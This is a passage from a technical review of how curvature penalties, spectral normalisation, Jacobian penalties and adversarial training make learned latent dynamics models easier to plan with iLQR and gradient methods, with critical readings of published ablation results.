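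The lemma's constant does not reflect this effect. If the latent space shrinks tenfold, a latent error of a given size changes the decoded image ten times as much, and the cost becomes ten times as sensitive to that error. But $c_{\text{lip}}$ measures sensitivity to changes in the image, so it stays the same, and the bound appears to tighten even though nothing has improved.

In the extreme case, the encoder maps every image to the same point, and the dynamics leave it there. The consistency and curvature losses are then both zero, but the planner cannot distinguish any two situations. The prediction loss rules out this collapse, since the decoder could not reconstruct different images from a single point. It does not fix the scale of the latent variables, so Levine and colleagues add a standard autoencoder loss with a weight of 0.01, which pulls them towards mean 0 and variance 1. They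 found this loss important for stable training, because no other term controls the scale explicitly.

The scale of the latent space also affects planning. The experiments measure distance to the goal in latent units with fixed weights, so doubling the scale of the latent space quadruples the goal term in the planning objective while leaving the effort term unchanged. Comparing penalty values from two separately trained models requires expressing both the noise and the resulting gap relative to the spread of each model's encodings.

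## What the curvature penalty does in iLQR experiments

Most of the experimental evidence on the curvature penalty comes from three papers from 2019 and 2020. Levine and colleagues tested PCC on five simulated tasks in which iLQR plans from images. Their models were tiny by current standards. The latent dynamics network for the planar task had two hidden layers of 20 units.

### Five tasks

| Task | Start | Goal region | Latent variables |
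|---|---|---|---|
| Planar navigation | One of three corners | Within a distance of 2 from the fourth corner | 2 |
| Pendulum swing-up | Hanging down | Within 30° of upright | 3 |
| Cart-pole balancing | Within 30° of upright | Within 18° of upright | 8 |
| Three-link arm | Hanging down | Sum of the link angles within 30° of upright | 8 |
| Driving simulator | Drifting away from the lane's centre | Within 1 of the centre of a lane about 18 wide | 8 |

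Runs lasted from 40 steps on the planar task to 400 on the pendulum. In every task except the planar one, each observation consisted of two images taken at different times, because a single image does not show velocity. The training sets ranged from 5,000 transitions for the planar task to 30,000 for the arm and the car. The agent replanned after every action.

Levine and colleagues trained ten models for each method and task, and ran ten control problems with each model. The score is the average share of time steps the system spends in the goal region. The total includes the steps needed to get there, so even a perfect controller would score below 100 per cent on most of these tasks.

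### Results with and without the penalty

All figures are percentages of time steps in the goal region, without noise in the dynamics.

| Task | RCE | E2C | PCC | PCC, no curvature penalty | PCC, amortised penalty | PCC, no consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar | 2.1 | 5.5 | 35.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| Pendulum | 24.7 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| Cart-pole | 59.5 | 7.3 | 54.3 | 17.4 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
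| Three-link arm | 1.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Driving | 27.4 | 28.2 | 60.7 | – | – | – |

PCC had the highest average on every task except the cart-pole, where RCE was slightly ahead. The penalty accounts for only part of this lead. Without it, PCC still did far better than E2C and RCE on the planar task, and somewhat better on the pendulum and the arm.

Removing the penalty lowered the score on all four tasks in the ablation, but only the cart-pole result is clear. The cart-pole score fell by 36.9 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.2 points. The planar score fell by 6.1 points with a standard error of about 4.9, so chance could easily explain the drop. Chance could also explain the pendulum's drop of 8.4 points, and the arm's drop of 5.7 is borderline.

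The true uncertainty is probably larger than reported, because the standard errors appear to treat all 100 runs as independent, but the ten runs with each model share that model's faults. On the planar task, the best of the ten models scored 72.1 per cent and the average was 35.7. Ten scores with that average and maximum have a standard error of at least 4.0, but the reported figure is 3.4.

A model's performance also depends a lot on luck in training. On the pendulum, the best E2C model scored 89.7 per cent and the best PCC model scored 90.3, although the averages for the two methods differ by 12 points. PCC did better on average because more of its training runs produced a usable model.

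Levine and colleagues say that models trained without the amortised version did "slightly better". This is fair for the pendulum, but on the cart-pole the amortised version lost 40 points and did no better than no penalty. The same was true on the arm. A possible reason is the number of extra outputs the network needs to stand in for the Jacobians, which is 8 for the planar task and 12 for the pendulum, but 72 for the cart-pole and 88 for the arm. If these outputs are inaccurate, the penalty pushes the dynamics towards the wrong linear approximation. This would be a serious limitation, because Levine and colleagues intended the amortised version for large latent spaces.

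The scores dropped steeply when Levine and colleagues added noise of variance 1 to the dynamics. PCC fell to 17.9 per cent on the planar task, 9.8 on the cart-pole and 0.5 on the arm. On the pendulum, it fell to 16.4, below E2C's 23.8. For comparison, a pendulum pointing in a random direction would be within 30° of upright 16.7 per cent of the time. The paper has no ablation with noise, so the evidence for the penalty is limited to deterministic systems.

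### PC3: the penalty without a decoder

During training, PCC needs a decoder that predicts every pixel of the next image, but the planner never uses it. *Predictive Coding for Locally-Linear Control* (Shu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) removes the decoder in a method called PC3. PC3 keeps the consistency and curvature losses but replaces image prediction with contrastive predictive coding, which trains the model to identify the true next image among alternatives.

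Take a batch of $K$ recorded transitions, with latent states $z_i$, actions $u_i$ and next latent states $z_i'$. Let $F(z'\mid z,u)$ be the probability density that the latent dynamics assign to $z'$. Training maximises

$$\ell_{\text{cpc}}=\mathbb E\,\frac1K\sum_i\ln\frac{F(z_i'\mid z_i,u_i)}{\frac1K\sum_jF(z_i'\mid z_j,u_j)}.$$

The fraction is large if the true state and action explain the next state much better than the other pairs in the batch do. An encoder that maps every image to the same point makes all the fractions equal to 1 and scores zero, so this objective prevents total collapse, as the decoder does in PCC. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Shu and colleagues prove that an encoder loses nothing needed for prediction if it preserves all the mutual information between the next observation and the current observation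 and action. The objective $\ell_{\text{cpc}}$ is a lower bound on the amount of this information that the latent space preserves.

A model can match well and still predict badly. In an example from the paper, state 1 always leads to 1 and state −1 always leads to −1. A model that predicts these values exactly has a squared error of 0 for the true pair and 4 for the wrong one. A model that predicts 10 and −10 has squared errors of 81 and 121. The difference is 40 instead of 4, so with a fixed variance the second model gets a better matching score, although its predictions are useless for planning. The consistency loss corrects this by rewarding a high density at the true next state.

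With the consistency loss, the encoder can again raise the density by shrinking the whole latent space. Shu and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to the encoding of the next image. Shrinking the space would then make the differences between states small relative to the noise, which would lower the matching score. They set the curvature weight to 7, compared with 1 in PCC, after trying 1, 3 and 7 on the planar task.

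The ablation uses two pendulum tasks, balancing and swing-up, with ten models for each version. It also reports the models' measured curvature penalty, map size and consistency score. The map size is the average squared distance of the encodings from their centre. The consistency score is a log-likelihood, so higher is better, but it also depends on the map size.

| Version | Map size | Consistency score | Curvature | Balance | Swing-up |
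|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PC3 | 16.2 | 2.13 | 0.03 | 99.1% | 58.4% |
| No curvature penalty | 66.1 | 2.34 | 0.56 | 96.9% | 21.7% |
| No consistency loss | 101.5 | −4.87 | 0.0025 | 31.1% | 7.5% |
| No latent noise | 0.04 | 20.83 | 0.0009 | 65.2% | 0% |
| No consistency loss or noise | 10.5 | −4.13 | 0.001 | 34.6% | 17.8% |

Removing the curvature penalty hardly affected balancing but cut the swing-up score by almost two thirds. The model without the penalty predicted the next latent state slightly better than the full model did, so worse one-step prediction cannot explain the lower score. This result is the strongest evidence that the penalty helps iLQR by making the model easier to linearise.

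The change in curvature is also too large for scale alone to explain. Without the penalty, the latent map was about twice as wide. Doubling the map's width alone could at most quadruple the measured penalty, but it rose about 19-fold. Shu and colleagues' plot of this map shows very sharp regions, where the dynamics have to bend strongly to follow the pendulum's motion.

### Low curvature with poor control

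The last three versions in the table had lower measured curvature than full PC3 but controlled the pendulum worse. In the version without latent noise, the low figure is uninformative because the encodings had collapsed to within about 0.2 of their centre, and squared differences between such close points are always small. In the version without the consistency loss, the map had expanded, which by itself can lower the measured curvature about sixfold.

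With both the consistency loss and the noise removed from PC3, the model was easy to linearise but predicted badly, and iLQR kept the pendulum balanced only a third of the time. The map was only slightly smaller than full PC3's, but the curvature was 30 times lower, so scale does not explain the result.

In a second test, Shu and colleagues removed differences in scale by freezing the encoder of a trained PC3 model and retraining only the latent dynamics, keeping the curvature penalty and the noise. Trained without the consistency loss, the dynamics had a curvature of 0.02 and scored 46.8 per cent on balancing and 18.1 per cent on swing-up. Trained without the matching objective, they had a curvature of 0.03 and scored 90.9 and 50.1 per cent. Since both used the same latent space, the difference comes from the dynamics. Their consistency scores were −21.9 and 2.2 respectively, so the model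 with slightly lower curvature had much greater model error.

### Does the distance to the goal explain the benefit?

The two pendulum tasks differ in how far the plan must move the pendulum. Balancing starts within 30° of upright, which is already inside the goal region. Swing-up starts with the pendulum hanging down, so iLQR has to change a random initial plan into one that carries it through half a turn.

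Distance should matter for three reasons. A plan that needs large changes suffers more from linearisation error. The slope of the real dynamics also varies more over a longer path. For example, gravity's pull on the pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle, whose slope stays between 0.87 and 1 within 30° of upright but ranges from −1 to 1 over a full swing-up. Finally, a longer path is more likely to cross one of the sharp regions in the latent map.

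However, the PCC ablation does not fit this explanation. In the cart-pole task, the pole starts within 30° of upright and needs to get within 18°, yet performance fell more on this task than on any other when Levine and colleagues removed the curvature penalty. The planar agent has to cross the whole area, but its drop in performance was small enough to be due to chance.

In the planar task, each action moves the agent in a chosen direction, so the dynamics are close to linear even without the curvature penalty. This explains the result and fits Watter and colleagues' success on a similar task with the same matrices everywhere.

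The cart-pole is more puzzling, because its real dynamics near the upright position are also close to linear. The curvature may come from the learned latent space instead. The cart-pole has four state variables but its model has eight latent ones, so the encoder can fold or twist the four-dimensional set of states inside an eight-dimensional space. The latent dynamics then have to curve to follow the folds, even over short distances. The three-link arm, with six state variables and eight latent ones, lost much less, though its score was low to begin with. Distance, physical nonlinearity and the size of the latent space all vary together across these tasks, so the ablations cannot separate their effects. A simple test would be to train the cart-pole model with four latent variables, with and without the penalty.

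### Different scores for the same method

Three papers report results for PCC with iLQR on versions of the same four tasks, and the scores differ widely:

| Task | Levine and colleagues | Shu and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar | 35.7% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Pendulum swing-up | 58.7% | 26.4% | 86.6% |
| Cart-pole | 54.3% | 94.4% | 83.6% |
| Three-link arm | 18.8% | 14.2% | 4.4% |

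Run length explains part of this. Shu and colleagues shortened the pendulum runs from 400 steps to 100 and the cart-pole runs from 200 to 50, to save computation. A controller that takes 40 steps to swing the pendulum up and then holds it there scores 90 per cent over 400 steps but 60 per cent over 100. Shortening the run can have the opposite effect on the cart-pole, where a pole that stays up for 45 steps and then falls scores about 23 per cent over 200 steps but 90 per cent over 50. The reported scores moved in these directions, down for the pendulum and up for the cart-pole.

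Levine and colleagues and Shu and colleagues both used runs of 40 steps, so run length does not explain why their planar scores differ. Shu and colleagues gave PCC a curvature weight of 8 instead of 1, and a consistency weight of 8 instead of 7. The average rose by 21 points, but the best model scored about the same, 75.5 per cent compared with 72.1. The heavier penalty may have made good training runs more common, but the implementation also changed, so this is only a guess. VinAI's *PCC pytorch* (2019), a public reimplementation, reports an average of about 48 per cent on the planar task and a best of 76. Its example command also sets both weights to 8.

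Cui and colleagues used the original weights and, on the planar, pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the original run lengths. However, they trained on less data (5,000 transitions instead of 20,000 for the pendulum, and 4,096 instead of 30,000 for the arm) and widened the planar goal region from a distance of 2 to 5. Less data may explain the low score on the arm, but it cannot explain the high score on swing-up. On that task, their best PCC model scored 97.4 per cent over 400 steps, so it spent about 10 steps outside the goal region, compared with about 39 for the best model in Levine and colleagues' paper. The simulated pendulum or its controls may well have differed between the two papers.

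On swing-up, the averages for PCC span 60 points across papers, which is more than the penalty's effect in any ablation. Measuring that effect therefore requires comparing versions within one paper, which share the same task and code.

### The comparison with SOLAR

Shu and colleagues also compared PC3 with SOLAR, an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues. SOLAR restricts its latent dynamics to be linear everywhere, so they have no curvature and need no penalty.

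| Task | PC3 | PCC | SOLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar | 74.4% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| Pendulum balance | 99.1% | 91.9% | 67.0% |
| Pendulum swing-up | 58.4% | 26.4% | 35.4% |
| Cart-pole | 96.3% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Three-link arm | 42.4% | 14.2% | 0% |

SOLAR beat PCC on the planar task and swing-up but failed completely on the arm. Shu and colleagues suggest that restricting the model to linear dynamics can hurt control, because such a model may not be able to represent the real dynamics. But SOLAR also uses its own planner, learns from whole runs with random actions instead of uniformly sampled states, and trains a separate model for each pair of start and goal, whereas PC3 and PCC reuse one model for all ten problems. PC3 trained 1.85 times as fast as PCC and 53 times as fast as SOLAR.

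SOLAR's scores depend even more on the set-up than PCC's do. On the cart-pole, it scored 91.2 per cent in Shu and colleagues' 50-step runs but 10.6 per cent in Cui and colleagues' tests, which varied the start. Fixing the start raised the lower score only to 14.6 per cent. On the planar task, fixing the start and goal and adding training data raised the score from 5.8 to 26.7 per cent.

### CARL: the penalty without iLQR

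If the penalty works by reducing linearisation error, it should matter less for a method that does not linearise the dynamics. Cui and colleagues partly test this with CARL, their combination of the curvature loss and soft actor-critic. The offline version first trains a model with losses similar to PCC's, then trains a policy on simulated rollouts of that model. They trained 25 models and ran ten control problems with each.

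Offline CARL scored higher than PCC on all four tasks. The gain was small on swing-up, from 86.6 to 88.4 per cent, and moderate on the cart-pole, from 83.6 to 91.1. It was larger on the planar task, from 38.9 to 63.4, and on the arm, from 4.4 to 63.2. Both methods penalised curvature with the same weight, so the penalty had not made the arm's model suitable for iLQR, although another algorithm could use a similar model well.

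Cui and colleagues attribute iLQR's failures to latent maps with twists and folds, which they found in the worst models. This is plausible, but iLQR and soft actor-critic differ in more than linearisation. iLQR improves a single plan locally and can get stuck, whereas soft actor-critic tries many actions from many states before it settles on a policy. Soft actor-critic was also not always more robust, since its five worst models on swing-up averaged 57.2 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent for the five worst with iLQR.

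The ablation tests the curvature loss directly, using the online version of CARL, which alternates between training the model, improving the policy and collecting new data with that policy. Removing the prediction or consistency loss hurt performance badly, while removing the curvature loss had a relatively minor effect. On swing-up and the cart-pole, online CARL already scored about 95 per cent, so the penalty had little room to help. But it scored only 68.0 per cent on the planar task and 62.2 per cent on the arm, where a large benefit would have been visible.

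A third version of CARL changes where the model is accurate instead of how smooth it is. It gives more weight in training to transitions that turned out better than the policy's value estimate. This raised the planar score from 68.0 to 71.1 per cent but lowered the arm score from 62.2 to 55.1 per cent, possibly because the exponential weights made training unstable.

### Later uses

There are few independent replications. Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh co-authored the PCC, PC3 and CARL papers. VinAI, which published the reimplementation, also employed Hung Bui, a co-author of PCC and PC3. There appears to be no ablation of the penalty with iLQR from 2025 or 2026, so its effect on large modern world models is unknown.

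*Learn Proportional Derivative Controllable Latent Space from Pixels* (2021) builds on PC3, including its curvature penalty, to learn a latent space for a proportional-derivative controller. This much simpler controller does no planning and sets the action from the current error and its rate of change.

iLQR is still used for planning in latent spaces. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies it to image-based tasks that include moving a cube and handling a rope, and replans after every action. In a two-stage version, MPPI first searches for a plan over 45 steps, and iLQR then smooths and tracks the result over 15 steps at a time. MPPI gives iLQR a better nominal trajectory than a random action sequence would, so iLQR needs to make only small corrections. This reduces the linearisation error without changing the model's curvature.

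## Other ways to make a learned model smooth

The curvature penalty limits how fast a model's slope changes, while most other ways of smoothing a model limit the slope itself. A model's slope can be steep but nearly constant, or small but quickly changing.

### Slope and change of slope

The model $\hat f(x,u)=3x+u$ is linear, so its curvature penalty is zero and iLQR's approximation of it is exact. But it triples the distance between any two states at every step under the same controls, so an error of 0.001 in the first state grows to 59 in ten steps. Detecting this problem requires a first-order test, which limits the slope, because a second-order test limits only the change of slope.

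The reverse is true of $\hat f(x)=0.5x+0.0004\sin(1000x)$. Its slope stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so errors in the state shrink at every step. But its second derivative reaches 400, and the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 0.003 units of $x$.

A limit on slope restricts the linearisation error only weakly. If the slope's magnitude never exceeds $L$, the model and its tangent differ by at most $2Lr$ at a distance $r$. The earlier bound from the second derivative, $\tfrac12Mr^2$, shrinks with the square of the step, so only that bound guarantees that the error in iLQR's approximation shrinks faster than the step.

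### Lipschitz bounds

Limits on slope are more useful against errors that grow along a rollout. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) extends the earlier rollout bound to systems with random outcomes. It measures the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the real system moves a state by $+1$ or $-1$ at random and the model moves it by $+1.1$ or $-1.1$, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. The KL divergence is infinite whenever the two step sizes differ, however slightly.

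As before, if the one-step error is at most $\Delta$ at every state, the error after $n$ steps is at most

$$\Delta\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}).$$

Over 20 steps, the sum is 8.8 for $K=0.9$, 20 for $K=1$ and 187 for $K=1.2$. A one-step error of 0.01 can therefore grow to 0.09, 0.2 or 1.9. The bound is tight, because the error reaches it when the real system is $Kx$ and the model is $Kx+\Delta$.

Here $K$ is the smaller of the model's Lipschitz constant and the real system's. The earlier bound used only the model's constant, but the real system's also works. If the predicted state is a distance $e$ from the real one, running the real system from both states gives outputs at most $K_{\text{real}}\,e$ apart, and the model's error at the predicted state adds at most $\Delta$. Both bounds hold, so the lower one applies. However, the new bound requires the model to be accurate at the predicted states,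 which may be far from the training data in a planner's rollouts.

Forcing the model's Lipschitz constant below the real system's makes some one-step error unavoidable. If the real system stretches distances by a factor of 1.2, two states that are 2 apart have successors 2.4 apart. A model with $K=0.9$ must place those successors within 1.8 of each other, so it is wrong by at least 0.3 for one of them. With $\Delta=0.3$, the bound over 20 steps is 2.6, worse than the 1.9 for the steeper model with a one-step error of 0.01.

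Asadi and colleagues found such a trade-off in experiments on the cart-pole and the pendulum. They limited the size of the network's weights, which limits its Lipschitz constant. For each limit, they trained 20 models, took the one with the median validation error, trained a policy in it, and tested the policy on the real task. An intermediate limit worked best on both tasks. Small weights also restrict which functions a network can fit, so this test does not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constant.

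### Spectral normalisation

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a simple function, such as the rectified linear unit, that never increases distances. The largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector is its largest singular value. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by this value, so no layer increases distances and the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most 1.

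Normalising each layer separately can flatten a network more than intended. Suppose one layer multiplies two variables by 2 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. Together they multiply both variables by 0.2, which is already below the limit of 1. Normalisation halves both matrices, and the combined factor drops to 0.05. The guarantee also depends on what the network predicts. If it predicts the change in the state, and the planner adds this to the current state, the complete model can still have a Lipschitz constant of 2.

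Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods*, used spectral normalisation when training policies by differentiating through a learned model. They roll the policy out in the model, treating the random noise as a fixed input, and differentiate the total reward with respect to the policy's parameters. Over long rollouts, these gradients can become useless. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2019), in *PIPPS*, found that the gradients both grew very large and pointed in essentially random directions, so shrinking them would not help.

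For a rollout of $h$ steps and $N$ samples, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of the gradient that grows, apart from factors due to discounting, like

$$\frac{h^4}{N}\,(L_{\hat f}\,L_\pi)^{4h},$$

where $L_{\hat f}$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the model and the policy, and any constant below 1 counts as 1. If both constants are 1.1, the last factor is about 10 for 3 steps and 93,000 for 15. If neither exceeds 1, it stays at 1 for any number of steps.

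The experiments supported this. Without normalisation, training worked with short rollouts but failed with rollouts of 10 steps on a simulated two-legged walker and 15 steps on a one-legged hopper. Normalisation made training succeed at both lengths and greatly reduced the variance of the gradient. Zhang and colleagues normalised the policy as well as the model, so the benefit does not come from a smoother model alone.

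They also compared the model's gradients with the true derivatives from a differentiable simulator. Normalisation made the gradients more biased, but the policies improved. Training directly on the simulator's derivatives took 20 times as many steps to reach a comparable return on the hopper, and failed on the half-cheetah. Because the real system has abrupt contacts, its exact derivatives were less useful for training than the somewhat wrong derivatives of a smooth model.

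A gradient-based planner multiplies the same kind of Jacobians along its rollout, so limiting the slope to 1 would also stop its gradients from exploding, but they could still vanish. If the slope were 0.5 at every step, an action's effect on the state would shrink to about a millionth after 20 steps, and the planner would hardly adjust its early actions.

### Penalties on the size of the Jacobian

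Spectral normalisation limits the slope everywhere. A Jacobian penalty limits it only around the training data, by adding the size of the Jacobian there to the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\,\lVert J\rVert_F.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert J\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, added this penalty to a world model that generates rollouts for training an agent's policy. They tested the policies on two simulated robots, with distorted camera images or weaker gravity than in training. The table gives average rewards for $\lambda=0.01$.

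| Test condition | Walker, penalty | Walker, no penalty | Quadruped, penalty | Quadruped, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 967 | 967 | 972 | 968 |
| Strong noise on the whole image | 619 | 333 | 242 | 194 |
| Image rotated by 30° | 226 | 198 | 611 | 389 |
| Noise on 75% of the image | 685 | 447 | 305 | 170 |
| Gravity of 6 instead of 9.8 | 906 | 750 | 753 | 875 |
| Gravity of 2 | 679 | 381 | 401 | 329 |

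The penalty made almost no difference under the original conditions. It helped with every kind of image distortion and in five of the six tests with changed gravity, but not for the quadruped at a gravity of 6. It helped most when Fang and colleagues added biased random errors to the encoder's output during training. After 2 million steps, the quadruped's reward was 959 with the penalty and 33 without.

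They also doubled the length of the walker's training rollouts from 50 to 100 steps. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the reward after 200,000 steps was 936, compared with 571 without the penalty. By 280,000 steps the two rewards were close, at 911 and 887, so here the penalty mainly made learning faster.

However, the penalty pulls every slope towards zero, even when the slope is correct. Farenga and Manzoni argue that training should control the distance from the true Jacobian, since penalising size alone can lead to trivial solutions. For example, if the real system is $1.2x$, the model is $\hat ax$, and the states have mean 0 and variance 1, minimising the squared error plus $\lambda|\hat a|$ gives $\hat a=1.2-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the slope is 1.15, only 4 per cent too low, but over 20 steps the derivative of the final state with respect to the first is 16 instead of 38.

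### Derivative matching and bilinear models

Derivative matching avoids this pull towards zero by training the model on the true Jacobians. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Information Enhanced Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the loss

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\lVert\hat x_{t+1}-x_{t+1}\rVert+\alpha\bigl(\lVert\hat A_t-A_t\rVert+\lVert\hat B_t-B_t\rVert\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ come from a differentiable simulator. Their method, MB-MIX, then trains a policy on derivatives through the model's rollouts, averaged over several rollout lengths. In Brax, a differentiable robot simulator, the model trained with derivative matching was more useful than an ordinary one. *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to value functions, which predict long-run reward, and derives the target slopes by applying the chain rule through differentiable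 dynamics.

A model trained this way becomes about as smooth as the real system and no smoother. The training reduces the Jacobian error directly, but if the real slope is 3, the target slope is also 3, so errors still triple at every step. iLQR also still has to deal with any real curvature. The number of derivatives in the Jacobian grows with the square of the number of variables. A cart-pole model has 20, whereas a model with a latent space of 1,000 variables has a million for the state alone.

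Another option is to restrict the form of the model. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) uses latent dynamics of the form

$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+M(z_t)\,u_t,$$

where $M(z)$ is itself linear in $z$. For a fixed action, the next state is a linear function of the current one, and for a fixed state it is a linear function of the action. The only curvature left comes from the interaction between them. The Jacobians follow directly from the formula, and the planner uses them to build and minimise a quadratic approximation of its objective, much as iLQR does. As with the earlier linear models, this works only if the encoder can find coordinates in which the real dynamics nearly fit the form.

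### Adversarial World Modeling

Agrawal and colleagues smooth an existing world model by continuing its training on inputs chosen to make it fail. They call this Adversarial World Modeling. Their starting point is DINO-WM, a released world model with a fixed image encoder. Given a recorded latent state $z$, action $u$ and next latent state $z'$, the aim is

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{|\delta_z|\le\epsilon_z,\ |\delta_u|\le\epsilon_u}\bigl\lVert\hat f(z+\delta_z,u+\delta_u)-z'\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

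The radii $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_u$ limit each component of the perturbation. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so the algorithm approximates it in one step:

1. Draw a random perturbation within the radii.
2. Compute the derivative of the prediction error with respect to each component of the perturbation.
3. Move each component by 1.25 times its radius in the direction that increases the error, and cut it back to the radius if it overshoots.
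4. Train the model to predict the recorded next state from the perturbed input.

Each radius is a scaling factor times the standard deviation of the actions or latent states in the data. On the two maze-like tasks, PointMaze and Wall, the factor was 0.20 for the image part of the latent state and 0.08 for actions. On the other simulated tasks, it was 0.05 and 0.02, respectively.

The target in the last step belongs to the unperturbed input. The real system would usually respond a little to the perturbation, so the target is slightly wrong, and the model learns to respond less. For a model with one output that is nearly linear within a common radius $\epsilon$, the largest error is

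$$|r|+\epsilon\sum_i|J_i|,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary prediction error and the $J_i$ are the derivatives. With $r=0.1$, a radius of 0.05 and 20 inputs with slopes of 0.2, the worst-case error is 0.3. Training can reduce it by predicting better or by flattening the slopes, so the method resembles a Jacobian penalty.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the result on six simulated tasks, replanning after every action. For each decision, the gradient-based planner took 100 steps of Adam and CEM evaluated 9,000 sequences. The first four rows show success rates, and the last two show how closely a rope or a pile of particles matched its target shape, on a scale from 0 to 100.

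| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, adversarial training | Gradient, Online World Modeling | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 92 | 76 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 98 | 88 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 96 | 80 | 82 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 42 | 76 | – | 66 |
| Rope | 17.7 | 39.5 | – | 39.5 |
| Granular | 74.1 | 78.7 | – | 80.3 |

With adversarial training, gradient-based planning matched or came close to CEM on every task, in about a tenth of the time. Each figure comes from 50 trials. The gains from adversarial training on PointMaze and Reacher are too large to be chance, while those on PushT and Wall are a little over two standard errors. The leads over CEM on PointMaze and Reacher could be due to chance.

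The method also improved gradient-based planning of human body movements from first-person video, where each action has 48 components. On the longest horizon, CEM did worse than gradient-based planning even with the original model, though it searched this large space with only 1,280 sequences. Agrawal and colleagues also applied adversarial training to LeWorldModel, which keeps its latent states close to a Gaussian distribution. Success rose from 72 to 82 per cent on PushT and from 74 to 80 per cent on Wall, but with only 50 trials these differences could be due to chance.

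The first version of the paper, from December 2025, also reported results for open-loop plans, which are carried out without replanning. After adversarial training, success with Adam on PushT rose from 54 to 82 per cent, but success with CEM on Wall fell from 74 to 30 per cent. The revised version reports only results with replanning, so it doesn't confirm or explain the drop on Wall.

Other figures from the first version also point to poor long-range prediction on Wall, which frequent replanning can hide. With the adversarially trained model, the gradient-based planner succeeded in 94 per cent of trials with replanning but 34 per cent without. When Agrawal and colleagues searched for the worst perturbation in two steps instead of one, success without replanning dropped to 8 per cent, while success with replanning was still 90 per cent.

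### Online World Modeling

Agrawal and colleagues also tried to reduce model exploitation by retraining the model on the planner's mistakes. Their method, Online World Modeling, takes the start and end of a recorded trajectory, plans a route between them with the gradient-based planner, and executes the planned actions in the simulator. The encoder converts the resulting states into latent states, and the corrected trajectory is added to the training data. The method adapts DAgger, which retrains a policy on the states that policy reaches.

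Unlike adversarial training, this method gives the model correct targets for unfamiliar inputs, but it did not change the success rate on PushT or Wall. On PointMaze, it raised the success rate from 68 to 88 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for adversarial training.

### What the methods penalise and what they cost

The curvature penalty and Adversarial World Modeling both run the model at a perturbed input near a data point. The curvature penalty compares the output with the tangent from the data point, so it doesn't penalise a straight line, however steep. Adversarial World Modeling penalises any slope because it compares the output with the recorded next state. Unlike the curvature penalty with exact Jacobians, it has little effect on the earlier fine ripple, $0.001\sin(1000x)$, because no perturbation can change the ripple's value by more than 0.002.

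| Method | What it limits | Extra work in training | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature penalty | Change of slope near the data | Second derivatives of the network, or extra outputs | None |
| Spectral normalisation | Slope everywhere | Largest singular value of each layer | None |
| Jacobian penalty | Slope near the data | Second derivatives of the network | None |
| Derivative matching | Distance from the true slope | Second derivatives of the network and the true Jacobian | Differentiable simulator |
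| Adversarial World Modeling | Worst-case error near the data | One more derivative calculation per update | None |
| Online World Modeling | Error on planned trajectories | Planning and simulating new trajectories | Simulator |

Spectral normalisation probably needs the least computation, since a good running estimate of the singular value takes only a few matrix multiplications. Adversarial training roughly doubles the derivative calculations. On PointMaze, one pass through the data took 120 minutes with a one-step search and 201 with a three-step search, and the model trained with the three-step search did no better at planning with replanning. For Online World Modeling, the simulator can be the bottleneck. Simulating 25 steps of the Wall task took 4.5 seconds, while the world model took 0.03, so the 1,920 trajectories used there would take 2.4 hours if simulated one after another.

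### Smoothness or robustness to unfamiliar inputs

Adversarial training could help because it smooths the cost that the planner descends, or because it makes predictions more reliable on inputs outside the training data. Agrawal and colleagues favour the first explanation. When they plotted the predicted cost of PushT plans over a two-dimensional slice, they found that adversarial training removed many local minima and widened the basin around the best plan, while Online World Modeling hardly changed the surface. On PointMaze, adversarial training also narrowed the gap between the predicted and real distance to the goal, but Online World Modeling did not.

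The comparison between adversarial training and Online World Modeling is uneven because adversarial training involved more training data or more passes through it. Adversarial training used about 20,000 trajectories on PushT and 2,000 on PointMaze, whereas Online World Modeling used 6,000 and 500. On Wall, both used 1,920, but adversarial training went through them twice. More planner trajectories might have helped Online World Modeling.

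Agrawal and colleagues varied both scaling factors from 0 to 1 on Wall and found planning stable when both were between 0 and 0.2. Setting both to 0 removes the perturbation, leaving only more training on the original data. If planning was just as good with both at 0, then much of the gain on Wall comes from the extra training rather than from smoothness or robustness.

Some evidence also supports robustness. In the first version of the paper, the adversarially trained models had lower prediction error on planned trajectories than on recorded ones, on both PointMaze and Wall. Fang and colleagues' results fit this too, since their Jacobian penalty mattered only when something had changed or gone wrong. The spectral normalisation experiments are the clearest evidence for smoothness, because the variance of the gradient fell although its bias rose.

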